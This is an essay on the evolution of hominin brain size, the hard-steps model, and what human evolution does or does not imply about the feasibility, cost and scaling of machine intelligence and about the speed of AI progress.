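In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) used 285 individual skulls to separate changes in brain size within species from differences between species. To account for uncertainty, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different family trees, dates, body masses and, for disputed skulls, species labels. After adjusting for body size, they found that brains grew over time within species, and grew faster in later species, with no additional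 trend from one species to the next. Excluding or separating doubtful fossils did not change the result.

This is evidence against the idea that brain size jumped when new species appeared and then stayed the same. It is also evidence against a possibility that *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) discusses, that average brain size rose only because larger-brained species survived better, without any species changing. One weakness is that 184 of the 285 skulls had no matching estimate of body mass. In the main analysis, Püschel and colleagues gave each of these skulls a random value from the range for its species, so these skulls were unlikely to show any relation between brain and body size within species. They got similar results when they filled the gaps another way.

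Other researchers see a much less regular pattern. Tattersall finds that brains in a region hardly changed for long periods, and argues that steady social competition within species would have produced a smoother rise. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, 2026) compared six models of evolution using the shape and size of 87 skulls. The model of gradual selection in one direction received less than 4% of the support in every analysis of the braincase. For the main change in braincase shape on the way to *Homo sapiens*, 96% of the support went to a random walk, in which changes have no consistent direction.

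This doesn't show that large brains evolved by chance. Hubbe and Harvati grouped the skulls into only six steps on the line to living humans and five on the line to Neanderthals. A model of directional change has an extra quantity to estimate, so with so few steps it is chosen only if it fits much better than the other models. For braincase size in the human line, the best model was one with no lasting change, even though the braincase clearly grew from early *Homo* to *Homo heidelbergensis*. Leaving early *Homo* out of the Neanderthal line also changed which model was best. The result is a warning against assuming steady selection for intelligence, but the larger sample of skulls gives better evidence about brain size.

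### Small brains and late behaviour

Two late hominin species still had small brains. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, was about a metre tall and had a brain of around 430 ml. *Homo naledi* had a brain of between 465 and 610 ml, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Hominins could therefore survive for a long time with a brain little larger than a chimpanzee's.

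These fossils might also show that the brain's organisation matters more than its size. The same review describes the tools of *Homo floresiensis* as sophisticated and says that the species may have crossed water by boat. But Adam Brumm and colleagues (2006) found similar stone tools on Flores that are more than 700,000 years old, and a storm could have carried the species' ancestors there on floating vegetation. Ralph Holloway and colleagues (2018) found traces inside the skull of *Homo naledi* indicating that part of its frontal lobe had a human-like shape. Burying its dead and engraving cave walls would be strong evidence of complex thought in a small brain, but many archaeologists dispute claims that *Homo naledi* did these things. At present, these fossils are stronger evidence that brain growth was not inevitable than that brain size is unimportant.

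Brains as large as ours also evolved long before much of the behaviour that people regard as modern. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz (2018) found that *Homo sapiens* already had brains of modern size about 300,000 years ago. Shell beads in Morocco are about 140,000 years old, and the oldest known paintings of animals are about 50,000 years old. Some researchers therefore proposed that a late mutation, perhaps one affecting language, completed the human mind around 50,000 years ago.

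The ancestry of living people makes this unlikely. Carina Schlebusch and colleagues (2017) estimate that the ancestors of some southern African peoples began to separate from other humans 260,000 to 350,000 years ago. These peoples have the same capacity for language and culture as everyone else. A mutation essential to these abilities must therefore be older than the split or have spread through every population afterward, and nobody has found one that spread afterward.

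Neubauer and colleagues found that the human brain gradually became rounder and reached its present shape between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. This fits the archaeological timing better than changes in brain size do, but the link between brain shape and thought is weak. *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered* points out that researchers had inferred mental differences from the shape of Neanderthal brains without comparing them to the large variation among living people.

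Genetic dates are also hard to interpret. In *Did two pulses of evolution supercharge human cognition?*, Hawks discusses a study of gene variants linked to human traits, including brain and cognitive traits. The variants' ages peak around 1.1 million years ago and again within the last 150,000 years. However, researchers can link a variant to a trait only if some living people have the variant and others don't. A change that every human inherited, which is the kind most likely to separate us from apes, wouldn't appear in the data.

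The delay may be mostly cultural, because knowledge takes time to accumulate and small, scattered groups can lose it. The delay may also be shorter than it looks, because foragers make much of their equipment from wood, hide and plant fibre, which rot. Some researchers now question the whole category of modern behaviour (Sterelny and Hiscock 2025, *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?*). If culture explains the delay, then the delay is not evidence for a late change in the brain, but it does show that brain size alone is a poor guide to what people could do at a given time.

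### Does a short time mean a simple change?

Sarah Constantin's essay *Is Human Intelligence Simple?* tries to infer from this timing how complicated the change was. The reasoning is that evolution builds complicated machinery slowly, so if human intelligence appeared quickly, it may depend on only a few additions to an ape's brain. Some forecasts about AI rely on the same idea.

Roughly 240,000 generations of 25 years have passed since humans split from chimpanzees six million years ago. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that selection could replace one gene variant with another about once every 300 generations. At that rate, about 800 replacements could have happened since the split, and about 330 since brains began to grow rapidly 2.5 million years ago. Many geneticists think the real limit is higher, because selection can act on many variants at once. Eight hundred changes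 would be few compared with the millions of differences between the two genomes, but they would be enough for a good deal of new machinery, so the timing rules out little.

How much time selection had also depends on which change one dates. Brains grew over more than two million years, which gave selection plenty of time. Complex art and tools spread much faster, but if that spread was mostly cultural, it required no new genes.

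Some of the important changes may still well have been simple, because the genes NOTCH2NL and ARHGAP11B can enlarge the cortex without a new plan for building it. But a gene that keeps stem cells dividing for longer adds useful neurons only because the developing brain can already sort them into layers, connect them and adjust those connections through experience. The mechanisms that do this evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so human intelligence may be complex even if the changes that turned an ape's brain into a human one were simple.

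## Whether evolution shows that machine intelligence is within reach

Natural selection turned an ape's brain into a human one without planning or understanding anything. Some engineers and philosophers infer that people, who can plan, should be able to build an intelligent machine. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec made a comparison with flight: birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more formal version in *The Singularity* (2010):

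1. Evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

The argument gives good reason to think such a machine is possible in principle. Human brains are physical objects, so some arrangements of matter are generally intelligent, and nobody has shown that the arrangement must be made of living tissue. The words "before long" are much harder to justify. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that they depend both on human intelligence not having been extremely hard for evolution to produce and on engineers being able to solve such a problem about as well as evolution can.

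Evolution provides no evidence about the skill of engineers, so evidence that they can match what it produced has to come from elsewhere. Aeroplanes are an encouraging example, but living cells are a discouraging one, because they appeared within the first billion years of the Earth's history and engineers still can't build one from simple chemicals. Shulman and Bostrom concentrate on whether intelligence was hard to evolve, which it seems we should be able to learn from the history of life.

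### Observers always find that intelligence evolved

We seem unable to infer from our own existence how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in a billion billion planets with life, the people on that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves on worlds where observers evolved.

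Whether this is right depends on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers disagree about. Imagine a universe with a thousand planets that have life. Intelligence appears on 500 of them if it is easy to evolve, and on one if it is hard. Each civilisation has the same number of people, and we think the two cases are equally likely before considering our own existence.

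Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers who exist. Whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, every observer lives on a planet where it evolved. We should therefore expect to find ourselves on such a planet either way, so the probability that intelligence is easy to evolve stays at 50%.

Under the self-indication assumption, our existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. The easy case has 500 times as many, so its probability rises to 99.8%. Depending on the assumption used, our existence therefore either gives the feasibility argument no support or makes its main premise almost certain.

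The self-sampling result holds only if the universe is large enough to contain observers even when intelligence is hard to evolve. If hard evolution meant there was only a one-in-a-million chance of observers evolving anywhere, our existence would be strong evidence against the hard case under both rules. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, intelligence appears on one in 10^1000 living planets, so the universe would have to be vastly larger than the part we can see.

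The self-indication assumption makes the feasibility argument easy to defend, but it has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Suppose all the biological evidence made the 10^1000 case a trillion trillion times more probable than the easy one. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepted the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. Anyone who thinks there might be infinitely many observers like us would also have to become certain that there are. A conclusion about biology that no biological evidence could realistically overturn is a weak basis for predicting what engineers can do. The evidence matters more under the self-sampling assumption.

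### Clever animals on distant branches

A planet with observers must have at least one lineage that became intelligent, but it needn't have several. If clever animals also evolved outside our ancestry, the selection effect can't explain them. Biologists call the separate evolution of similar traits convergent evolution.

The last common ancestor of humans and crows lived about 300 million years ago. Crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and a captive crow called Betty bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Parrots and crows have more densely packed neurons than primates do. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number, and some researchers consider them comparable to the great apes. Whales and dolphins have large brains and complex social behaviour, but they lack hands or anything similar for making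 tools.

Octopuses are the most distantly related case. Their last common ancestor with us was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. For their body size, octopuses have more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles. They remember, solve problems and use tools.

Cephalopod brains also seem to have grown for different reasons from those many biologists propose for primates. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish, allowing for body size and shared ancestry. Species living on or near the seabed had brains 0.58 standard deviations larger than those of species in open water (95% interval 0.08 to 1.07). Species in shallower water also had larger brains, but species that gather in groups did not (estimate −0.26, interval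 −0.60 to 0.17).

The researchers registered their predictions beforehand, basing them on Muthukrishna's model of brains and culture. In this model, animals that learn alone can also evolve large brains if their surroundings offer enough food to those that learn how to get it. The result on group life is a weak test of the model, because the model allowed for a weak, absent or negative link with brain size, and only a clear positive link would have counted against it. The measure of group life was also crude, since it recorded only whether a species is solitary. None of the octopuses counted as sociable, but the estimate was similar among squid and cuttlefish alone. As with fruit-eating in primates, the link between brain size and habitat could mean that large-brained species were better able to live on the seabed.

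Octopuses are also an exception to the usual link between large brains, long lives and parental care. Most cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and squid) live short lives, die after breeding once and give their young little or no care. Basava and colleagues also found reports of cannibalism in 21 of the 79 species they studied. Clever animals can therefore evolve without long lives or parental care. But a young octopus has no parent to learn from, so octopuses probably don't pass on what they learn.

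These cases show that evolution can produce flexible learning from very different starting points and under different pressures. But they are less independent than they look. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, but all use light-sensitive proteins and some controlling genes inherited from a common ancestor. Nervous systems seem to have evolved only once, and the wormlike ancestor of these animals may have had some rare feature that made later intelligence possible. Similar behaviour can also come from different mechanisms, some of which may not extend to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted to other problems.

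### The last step

No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, so convergence can't show whether the step from an ape's level to ours was easy. In the imagined universe, suppose first that clever animals such as crows rarely evolve in the hard case. Then only 1% of the planets with observers have a second clever lineage, whereas in the easy case all of them do. Suppose instead that clever animals are common in both cases, but in the hard case they rarely evolve human-level intelligence. Then we would expect to find crows and octopuses in either case. The table gives the probability that intelligence is easy to evolve.

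| What we take into account | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Our own existence | 50% | 99.8% |
| Other clever lineages, if the difficulty comes before them | 99% | 99.998% |
| Other clever lineages, if the difficulty comes after them | 50% | 99.8% |

In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three possible explanations for the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, or the final step from such animals to humans may be very hard.

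The absence of a second species with human-level intelligence doesn't prove that the step was hard either. The first species to develop technology spreads everywhere and may prevent others from doing the same. People have caused many extinctions and may have contributed to those of other hominins. This could explain why no other species has reached our level since we did, but it doesn't explain why none reached it earlier.

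### How many lucky steps?

The timing of evolution is another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of ten billion years. The speed of evolution has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved in far less time than a star lasts, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer, it will appear on only a few planets, which will tend to be fairly old by then. Carter concluded that our evolution had depended on one or two "hard steps". His later update, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines a hard step as a necessary one that was unlikely to happen in the time available.

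The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the mathematics with locks. Someone has an hour to open five locks in order by trial and error, and we hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. One lock would normally take a hundred hours, but in the rare successful attempts it opens in a fraction of an hour, as do the other difficult locks. A lock that would normally take a million years would take about as long in a successful attempt. We therefore can't infer how improbable a hard step was from how long it took.

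The timing does suggest how many hard steps there were. If a planet is habitable for a time T and intelligence requires n hard steps, the last step happens on average at

n × T / (n + 1)

With Carter's figure of ten billion years, a single hard step would put the expected arrival of humans at five billion years, close to the actual 4.5 billion. More recent estimates are that the Earth will be habitable for only five or six billion years in total, because the Sun is growing hotter. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) uses 5.7 billion, and four steps then fit best. But some steps took a long time to have their full effect. Microbes began releasing oxygen by photosynthesis hundreds of millions of years before it built up in the air. If the next hard step could not happen during such delays, and the delays totalled 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls to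 between two and three steps. Watson's candidates for the hard steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the complex cells of animals and plants, and humans.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps. Researchers usually pick candidates that seem to have happened only once, but a change might look unique for reasons other than being hard. Biologists long thought that complex cells had taken in photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into permanent parts only once. They then discovered that a small group of amoebas did something very similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three species of this group are known, and if the group had died out early, nobody would have known about it. The first lineage to make a change may also occupy all the available habitats and leave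 no room for a second.

Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to the slow transformation of the Earth. People can live permanently only where oxygen is at least 53% to 59% of today's level, and the atmosphere reached this reliably only about 400 million years ago. For over 90% of its history, the planet could not have supported us. They don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, but evidence from other planets could help settle the question. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on planets where life has had enough time, whereas Watson expects them to be very rare.

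A lack of oxygen is a good explanation for why no civilisation arose in the first four billion years, but it doesn't explain why none arose for most of the last 400 million, when animals with brains already lived on land. Watson therefore still considers the human step unlikely. Mills and colleagues reply that other animals have nearly every component of human intelligence, and that it may have evolved several times among hominins before one species displaced the rest. However, Neanderthals and modern humans shared their ancestors until well under a million years ago, so their intelligence evolved at most partly independently.

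Most of this dispute doesn't affect the argument that machine intelligence is feasible. Engineers have electricity and don't need to evolve photosynthesis or complex cells, however unlikely those were. The important steps are the origin of nervous systems and the change from apes to humans. Under the hard-steps model, it is very unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees. If there were four hard steps in total and the last was recent, the chance that another also fell within the past six million years is about 0.4%.

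That result rules out a long series of lucky accidents in human evolution, but it is compatible with one accident, however improbable. Hominin brains grew gradually over more than two million years, which doesn't look like the result of one lucky event, although such an event could have started the process. So the human step was probably not extremely hard, but this judgement depends on what biologists know about the step, not on the fact that we exist.

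### Rerunning evolution on a computer

Engineers could in principle create intelligence without understanding it by simulating evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take. They assumed 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, for a total of 10^24 neurons, and multiplied by ten to include all other animals. Simulating one neuron takes from about one operation per second to about ten billion, depending on the level of detail. They calculated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would require between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second.

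The lower figure seems to be a mistake, since the estimate's own inputs give about 10^34. Either figure was far beyond the fastest supercomputer of the time, which managed 10^16. Another century of progress at the assumed pace would have raised supercomputer speed to about 10^31.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a report on how much computation it might take to train an AI system that transforms society. One of her six approaches, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* calls the evolution anchor, sets this amount equal to all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. She multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^25 operations per second to get 10^41 operations. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt revised the total to 1.8 × 10^40, a small change given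 how uncertain the inputs are.

According to Epoch AI's database, the largest training runs of 2025, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4, used around 5 × 10^26 operations. Cotra's figure is about 200 trillion times larger. Even if developers increased their computation fivefold every year, they would need about 20 years to reach it. Rerunning evolution is therefore not a practical route to machine intelligence in the near future.

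Cotra treated the figure as an upper bound, because people should need far less computation than evolution used. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been fatal, and selection often favoured smaller brains because they use less energy. Engineers could select for intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom say that this might reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or even 10^25, and that they know of no good way to tell which.

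There are also reasons to doubt that 10^41 is a true upper bound. The calculation counts only the computation in animals' brains, but *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that engineers would have to simulate the animals' environment too. A simpler environment might be enough, but nobody knows how simple it could be. The selection effect could also raise the estimate. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets like ours, engineers would need to simulate on average about a million Earths, which would take 10^47 operations.

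At best, the estimate gives an amount of computation that would be enough if intelligence did not evolve on Earth through unusual luck, and if an artificial environment that takes little computation to run would do. It can't show how much less computation would also be enough, which AI forecasters need to know.

### Does general intelligence last?

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) questions the feasibility argument's premise that general intelligence is a great success of evolution that engineers should want to repeat. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, while horseshoe crabs have existed for 450 million years and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion. Klotz argues that the lasting value of general intelligence is unproven and may be negative, so developers should have to show that the risks of building it are manageable.

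The comparison of ages is unfair to humans. Horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria are whole groups of species, whereas *Homo sapiens* is a single species, only 300,000 years old, and how long it will last cannot yet be known. Klotz also chose some of the longest-lasting groups. Many lineages without general intelligence have died out, including about three-quarters of all species when an asteroid struck 66 million years ago. A fair test would compare the extinction rates of more and less intelligent lineages of the same age and body size.

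Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2016) found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, because they develop slowly and have fewer young. Daniel Sol and colleagues (2007) found that birds with larger brains are less likely to die in a given period. Both can be true, since a larger brain can help each animal survive while slow development and fewer young leave the species slow to recover from losses. But people now cause most of the threats to wild mammals, so the mammal result may not show how large-brained species fared before humans existed.

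Klotz also points out that the survivors of mass extinctions tended to be small animals with varied diets, and that palaeontologists' lists of helpful traits don't include intelligence. This is weak evidence that intelligence doesn't aid survival, because most of those studies didn't test it. No animal alive at the time could have stored food for years or planned a shelter, as Klotz partly concedes.

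Klotz's most serious argument is that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of its own species. People developed nuclear weapons within about 10,000 years of starting to farm, and can now also engineer diseases. The danger is real, but it isn't clear that only intelligent species endanger themselves. As oxygen from cyanobacteria built up in the air, it probably removed greenhouse gases and helped to cause ice ages in which glaciers came close to the equator. The cyanobacteria survived, as humans have so far. Klotz suggests that we see no other civilisations because intelligent species destroy themselves, but the hard-steps model offers another explanation, which is that such species hardly ever evolve.

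Klotz is right that 300,000 years is too short to show that general intelligence lasts. But the evidence doesn't support his stronger suggestion that it shortens the life of a species, and there is even less support for the idea that any artificial general intelligence would share the weakness. Large-brained mammals are vulnerable because they breed slowly, whereas software can be copied in minutes. The danger from powerful technology could carry over to machines, since an AI system that speeds up research could also speed up weapons research. That is a reason for caution about what such systems are allowed to do, whether or not less intelligent species last longer.

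## Whether the step from apes to humans supports scaling alone

Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages split only six to eight million years ago. Since then, humans have gone from cracking nuts to building nuclear reactors. Some people infer that size explains most of the difference. They reason that evolution had too little time to redesign the brain, and that the most obvious change is its growth. On this view, an ape's brain may have needed only to be larger, and the same may be true of a language model.

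Jeff Hawkins makes the biological half of this argument in his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He thinks the human neocortex consists of about 150,000 small columns of cells that all run the same learning algorithm. According to the South China Morning Post's *In A Thousand Brains, Jeff Hawkins presents his theory of intelligence*, he builds on research showing that the neocortex grew by copying one basic circuit. One copy deals with a patch of skin, another with a tiny area of the retina. In a review quoted by Mind Matters (2021), Steven Byrnes reports Hawkins's point that a few million years is probably too short for evolution to discover several complex new abilities, but long enough to make more copies of something it already had. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) applies similar reasoning to AI and also cites as evidence that the human brain is a scaled-up primate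 brain.

Hawkins's argument is about copying one particular circuit that had evolved in mammals over a very long time. He doesn't think enlarging just any network would have the same effect, and he argues that current AI lacks essential features of the cortex. Cortical columns are also less uniform than his account suggests, since the main visual area in primates has far more neurons under each square millimetre of surface than the frontal lobe. The premise that there was little time for evolution is weak too, because even Haldane's cautious estimate leaves room for several hundred genetic changes since the split from other apes.

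### What tripling does for a language model

Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, which has an exponent of 0.076, tripling a model's parameters to match the difference in brain size cuts the loss by about 8%, since 3^(−0.076) is about 0.92. If cortical neurons are a better comparison than brain size, humans have about 2.5 times as many as chimpanzees, and the same law gives a cut of 7%. A larger brain might also learn from more experience, which corresponds to more training text. Under the later formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, tripling both the parameters and the training text removes between 26% and 31% of the reducible part of the loss. None of these reductions seems large enough to match the difference between a chimpanzee and a person.

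But loss is a poor measure of ability. The loss on each word fragment is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. Suppose that one fragment in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and that a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%. The loss on that fragment falls from 4.6 to 0.1. Averaged over the thousand fragments, the improvement is 0.0045, or about 0.2% of a total loss of 2. A model could therefore acquire a skill almost from nothing while its loss hardly changed. An 8% cut in loss could include many such gains, or come entirely from better spelling and better guesses at place names.

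Neuron counts are no easier to convert into ability. A chimpanzee has about four times as many cortical neurons as a rhesus macaque, a larger ratio than that between humans and chimpanzees. If ability depended only on this number, macaques and chimpanzees should differ more in ability than chimpanzees and humans do. Scaling alone could still explain the difference if ability jumps once a brain passes a certain size, but knowing where apes crossed that threshold wouldn't help anyone predict where it lies for machines.

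Comparing biological neurons with artificial ones adds another difficulty. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2024 talk that a network with ten layers should be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* objects that this treats an artificial neuron as computationally equivalent to a biological one. The objection is sound, because in 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron.

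### Why brains kept growing

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tries to work out what the growth of hominin brains reveals. He starts from the fact that a body can use energy for its brain, its immune system or anything else. If a little more energy would produce more offspring when used for the immune system than for the brain, selection should move energy to the immune system until extra energy would produce about as many offspring in either use.

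Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking brings little benefit, the brain should shrink, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting after buying more efficient bulbs. But hominin brains grew, so Yudkowsky concludes that improvements in how the brain worked must have raised the marginal fitness return on brain size (the extra offspring gained from a slightly larger brain).

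This doesn't tell us what size buys by itself, as a simple model shows. Suppose that the number of offspring an animal gains from a brain of size B, minus the number it loses by having to feed and grow it, is

net gain = a × B^k − c × B

Here *a* measures how well the brain is wired, and *c* is the number of offspring lost per unit of brain. The exponent *k* shows how fast returns diminish. If *k* is close to 1, doubling the brain almost doubles the benefit, and if close to 0, a larger brain adds very little. Selection should favour the size at which adding a little more brain would gain as much as it loses. For that size to triple while *c* stays the same, *a* must rise by a factor of 3^(1−*k*).

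| k | Improvement in wiring needed to triple the brain | Benefit gained from tripling the brain alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 116% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 169% |

In every row, the brain's size and its total benefit both triple. Wiring accounts for most of the benefit in the first row and size for most of it in the last, but we can't determine from fossils which row is right. The growth of hominin brains is therefore compatible with almost any view of what size alone can do.

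Yudkowsky's reasoning also has a gap, because the best brain size in the model rises if c falls. With k at 0.5, a 42% fall in c would triple the best brain size without any better wiring. Richer food and help with raising children could have lowered c, so better wiring is a likely explanation of brain growth but not the only one.

Yudkowsky has a separate reason for thinking that wiring mattered most. He argues that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain were enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. Experiments support the point about speed, as guppies bred for large or small brains differed in brain size by about 9% after only two generations. However, hominin brains may have expanded slowly over generations because they needed so much energy and such long childhoods, so the slow pace is only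 weak evidence that better wiring had to evolve first.

Yudkowsky takes the chimpanzee brain to be a quarter the size of ours, and concludes only that hominins did not need brains a hundred times larger to become human. This counts against theories in which every small gain in intelligence requires an exponential increase in computing power, but not against the scaling laws for language models, which describe the effect of changing only model size, data and compute.

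Differences among living people also suggest that brain size is only a small part of the explanation. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ, and larger, later studies put it nearer 0.2. Even at 0.3, brain size would account for only 9% of the variation in IQ, and childhood nutrition or disease could produce some of that. People whose brains are 25% larger than average are not superintelligent.

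### Whether AI developers could miss what evolution missed

Other writers use the gap between apes and humans to predict that AI will improve suddenly. Our ancestors had nearly all of our brain machinery but almost none of our effect on the world, so an AI system might also seem unimpressive until developers make one small addition. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*.

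Christiano argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology and science because evolution wasn't selecting them for either. Evolution can't look ahead, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, though their group may gain a lot. Once these abilities began to help individuals, evolution could improve them quickly. But AI developers want useful systems from the start and will adopt small improvements as they find them. Christiano therefore expects the usefulness of AI to rise fairly smoothly, although he still gives a sudden rise about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

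Christiano's point was about the speed of progress, but it also weakens the argument about size. The gain in ability looks vast because we measure it by things such as science, which selection did not favour while brains grew. If selection had rewarded toolmaking in chimpanzees for a million years, they might now do far more with brains of the same size. So we can't tell from evolutionary history how much ability a larger brain adds when training targets that ability throughout.

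In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo breaks Christiano's reply into two claims. He gives a 50% probability to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the second, that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%, but Ngo calls his numbers very rough and says he changed his own view only slightly.

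He doubts the claim about animals mainly because culture may be nearly useless until a species can copy skills well. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds 90% of the time, the first failure comes on average at the tenth attempt. At 95%, it comes at the twentieth. A small improvement in memory or attention can therefore make a skill last twice as long, which gives later generations more time to build on it. If so, the sudden gain came from how culture works, and would have happened even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along.

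Ngo thinks it slightly more likely that selection for cultural skills was weak. Language needs both a speaker and a listener who trusts what the speaker says. But other forms of cooperation have overcome such problems by starting among relatives, so it is unclear why language couldn't have started that way much earlier. Ngo gives only a 15% probability to the remaining explanation, that advanced cultural skills are too complex for other animals to evolve.

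There is better evidence for his doubt about developers. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* described the limits of simple networks. Ngo also suspects that nobody watching chimpanzees would have predicted how much culture could achieve. Developers are also limited to training systems on what they can measure. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* similarly argues that developers have mostly optimised narrow substitutes for intelligence. It treats human evolution as weak evidence that small changes can bring sudden gains.

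I think Christiano is right that this history is a poor guide to the speed of AI progress, because people can aim at abilities that evolution could not select for in advance. They also know that humans exist and that culture works, as Ngo acknowledges. But Ngo's objection to scaling alone is serious. If human ability depended on a simple change that made culture possible, a company that only enlarged its models could miss the equivalent change.

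Larger models may also make such a design change more valuable. Yudkowsky gives the example of a million-dollar innovation that improves everything a company does by 1%, which would be a bad purchase for a company worth ten million dollars but a good one for a company worth a billion. Ngo likewise suspects that new ideas in current AI research have more effect when more computing power is available. If they are right, it is a mistake to ask whether size or design matters more, because the effect of each depends on the other.

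Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects another version of the argument for a sudden jump. In this version, evolution produced brains that learn much faster than evolution does, and AI training will produce something similar. Pope attributes the human jump largely to culture, which let each generation keep what earlier ones had learned. On this account too, the jump does not measure what a larger brain can do.

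### A steeper line for hominins

Sutskever has used the fossil record to argue for something other than simply enlarging models. In a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, he said that pretraining on ever more data was approaching its limits, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024) reports.

*An observation on self-play* describes one of Sutskever's slides, a graph of brain mass against body mass. Most of the animals lay along one line, but hominins followed a steeper one. Sutskever concluded that nature has more than one scaling law, and that AI researchers have so far identified only the first. This is an argument against scaling alone, because it implies that developers should look for something else to scale instead of continuing with the scaling law they know.

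Recent data support the steeper line. *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026) compares living primates with 16 kinds of fossil hominin, including the small-brained *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi*. The slopes in the table are exponents in the power law that links brain size to body size.

| Group | Species | Slope | Increase in brain size when body size doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
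| Living primates except humans | 224 | 0.80 | 74% |
| All fossil hominins | 16 | 1.19 | 128% |
| Fossil *Homo* | 7 | 1.27 | 141% |

The curved relation across mammals can't explain this difference, because it predicts a shallower slope for larger animals, not a steeper one. But the hominin slopes are very uncertain. The study reports that they differ significantly from the slope in other primates when it analyses the groups together. The slope for the seven species of *Homo* alone has a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.8, which includes the ordinary primate slope. The study also didn't correct for shared ancestry.

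A line through the species could also be steep without any new rule connecting brains to bodies, if selection favoured larger brains and larger bodies for separate reasons. From *Homo habilis* to fossil *Homo sapiens*, average brain size grew about 2.4 times and average body mass about 1.8 times. The best evidence for a real connection is that *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi* lived late but had both small brains and small bodies.

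Even if the steeper slope is real, it may have little to do with how brains think. The study's hypothesis is that the slope changed about three million years ago because pregnancy and the rate of fetal growth changed. That would explain how hominins came to have larger brains for their bodies, but it wouldn't show that their neurons produced intelligence in a new way.

Sutskever's chart plots brain size against body size, not intelligence. *Homo floresiensis* lies almost exactly on the steep *Homo* line even though its brain was about the size of a chimpanzee's, because its body was small too. The study warns against assuming that hominins with larger bodies and brains were more capable, and suggests that cultural innovations may have mattered more. Its claim that differences in brain size among living people have no observable effect on cognitive ability is too strong, because brain size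 has a small but real correlation with IQ.

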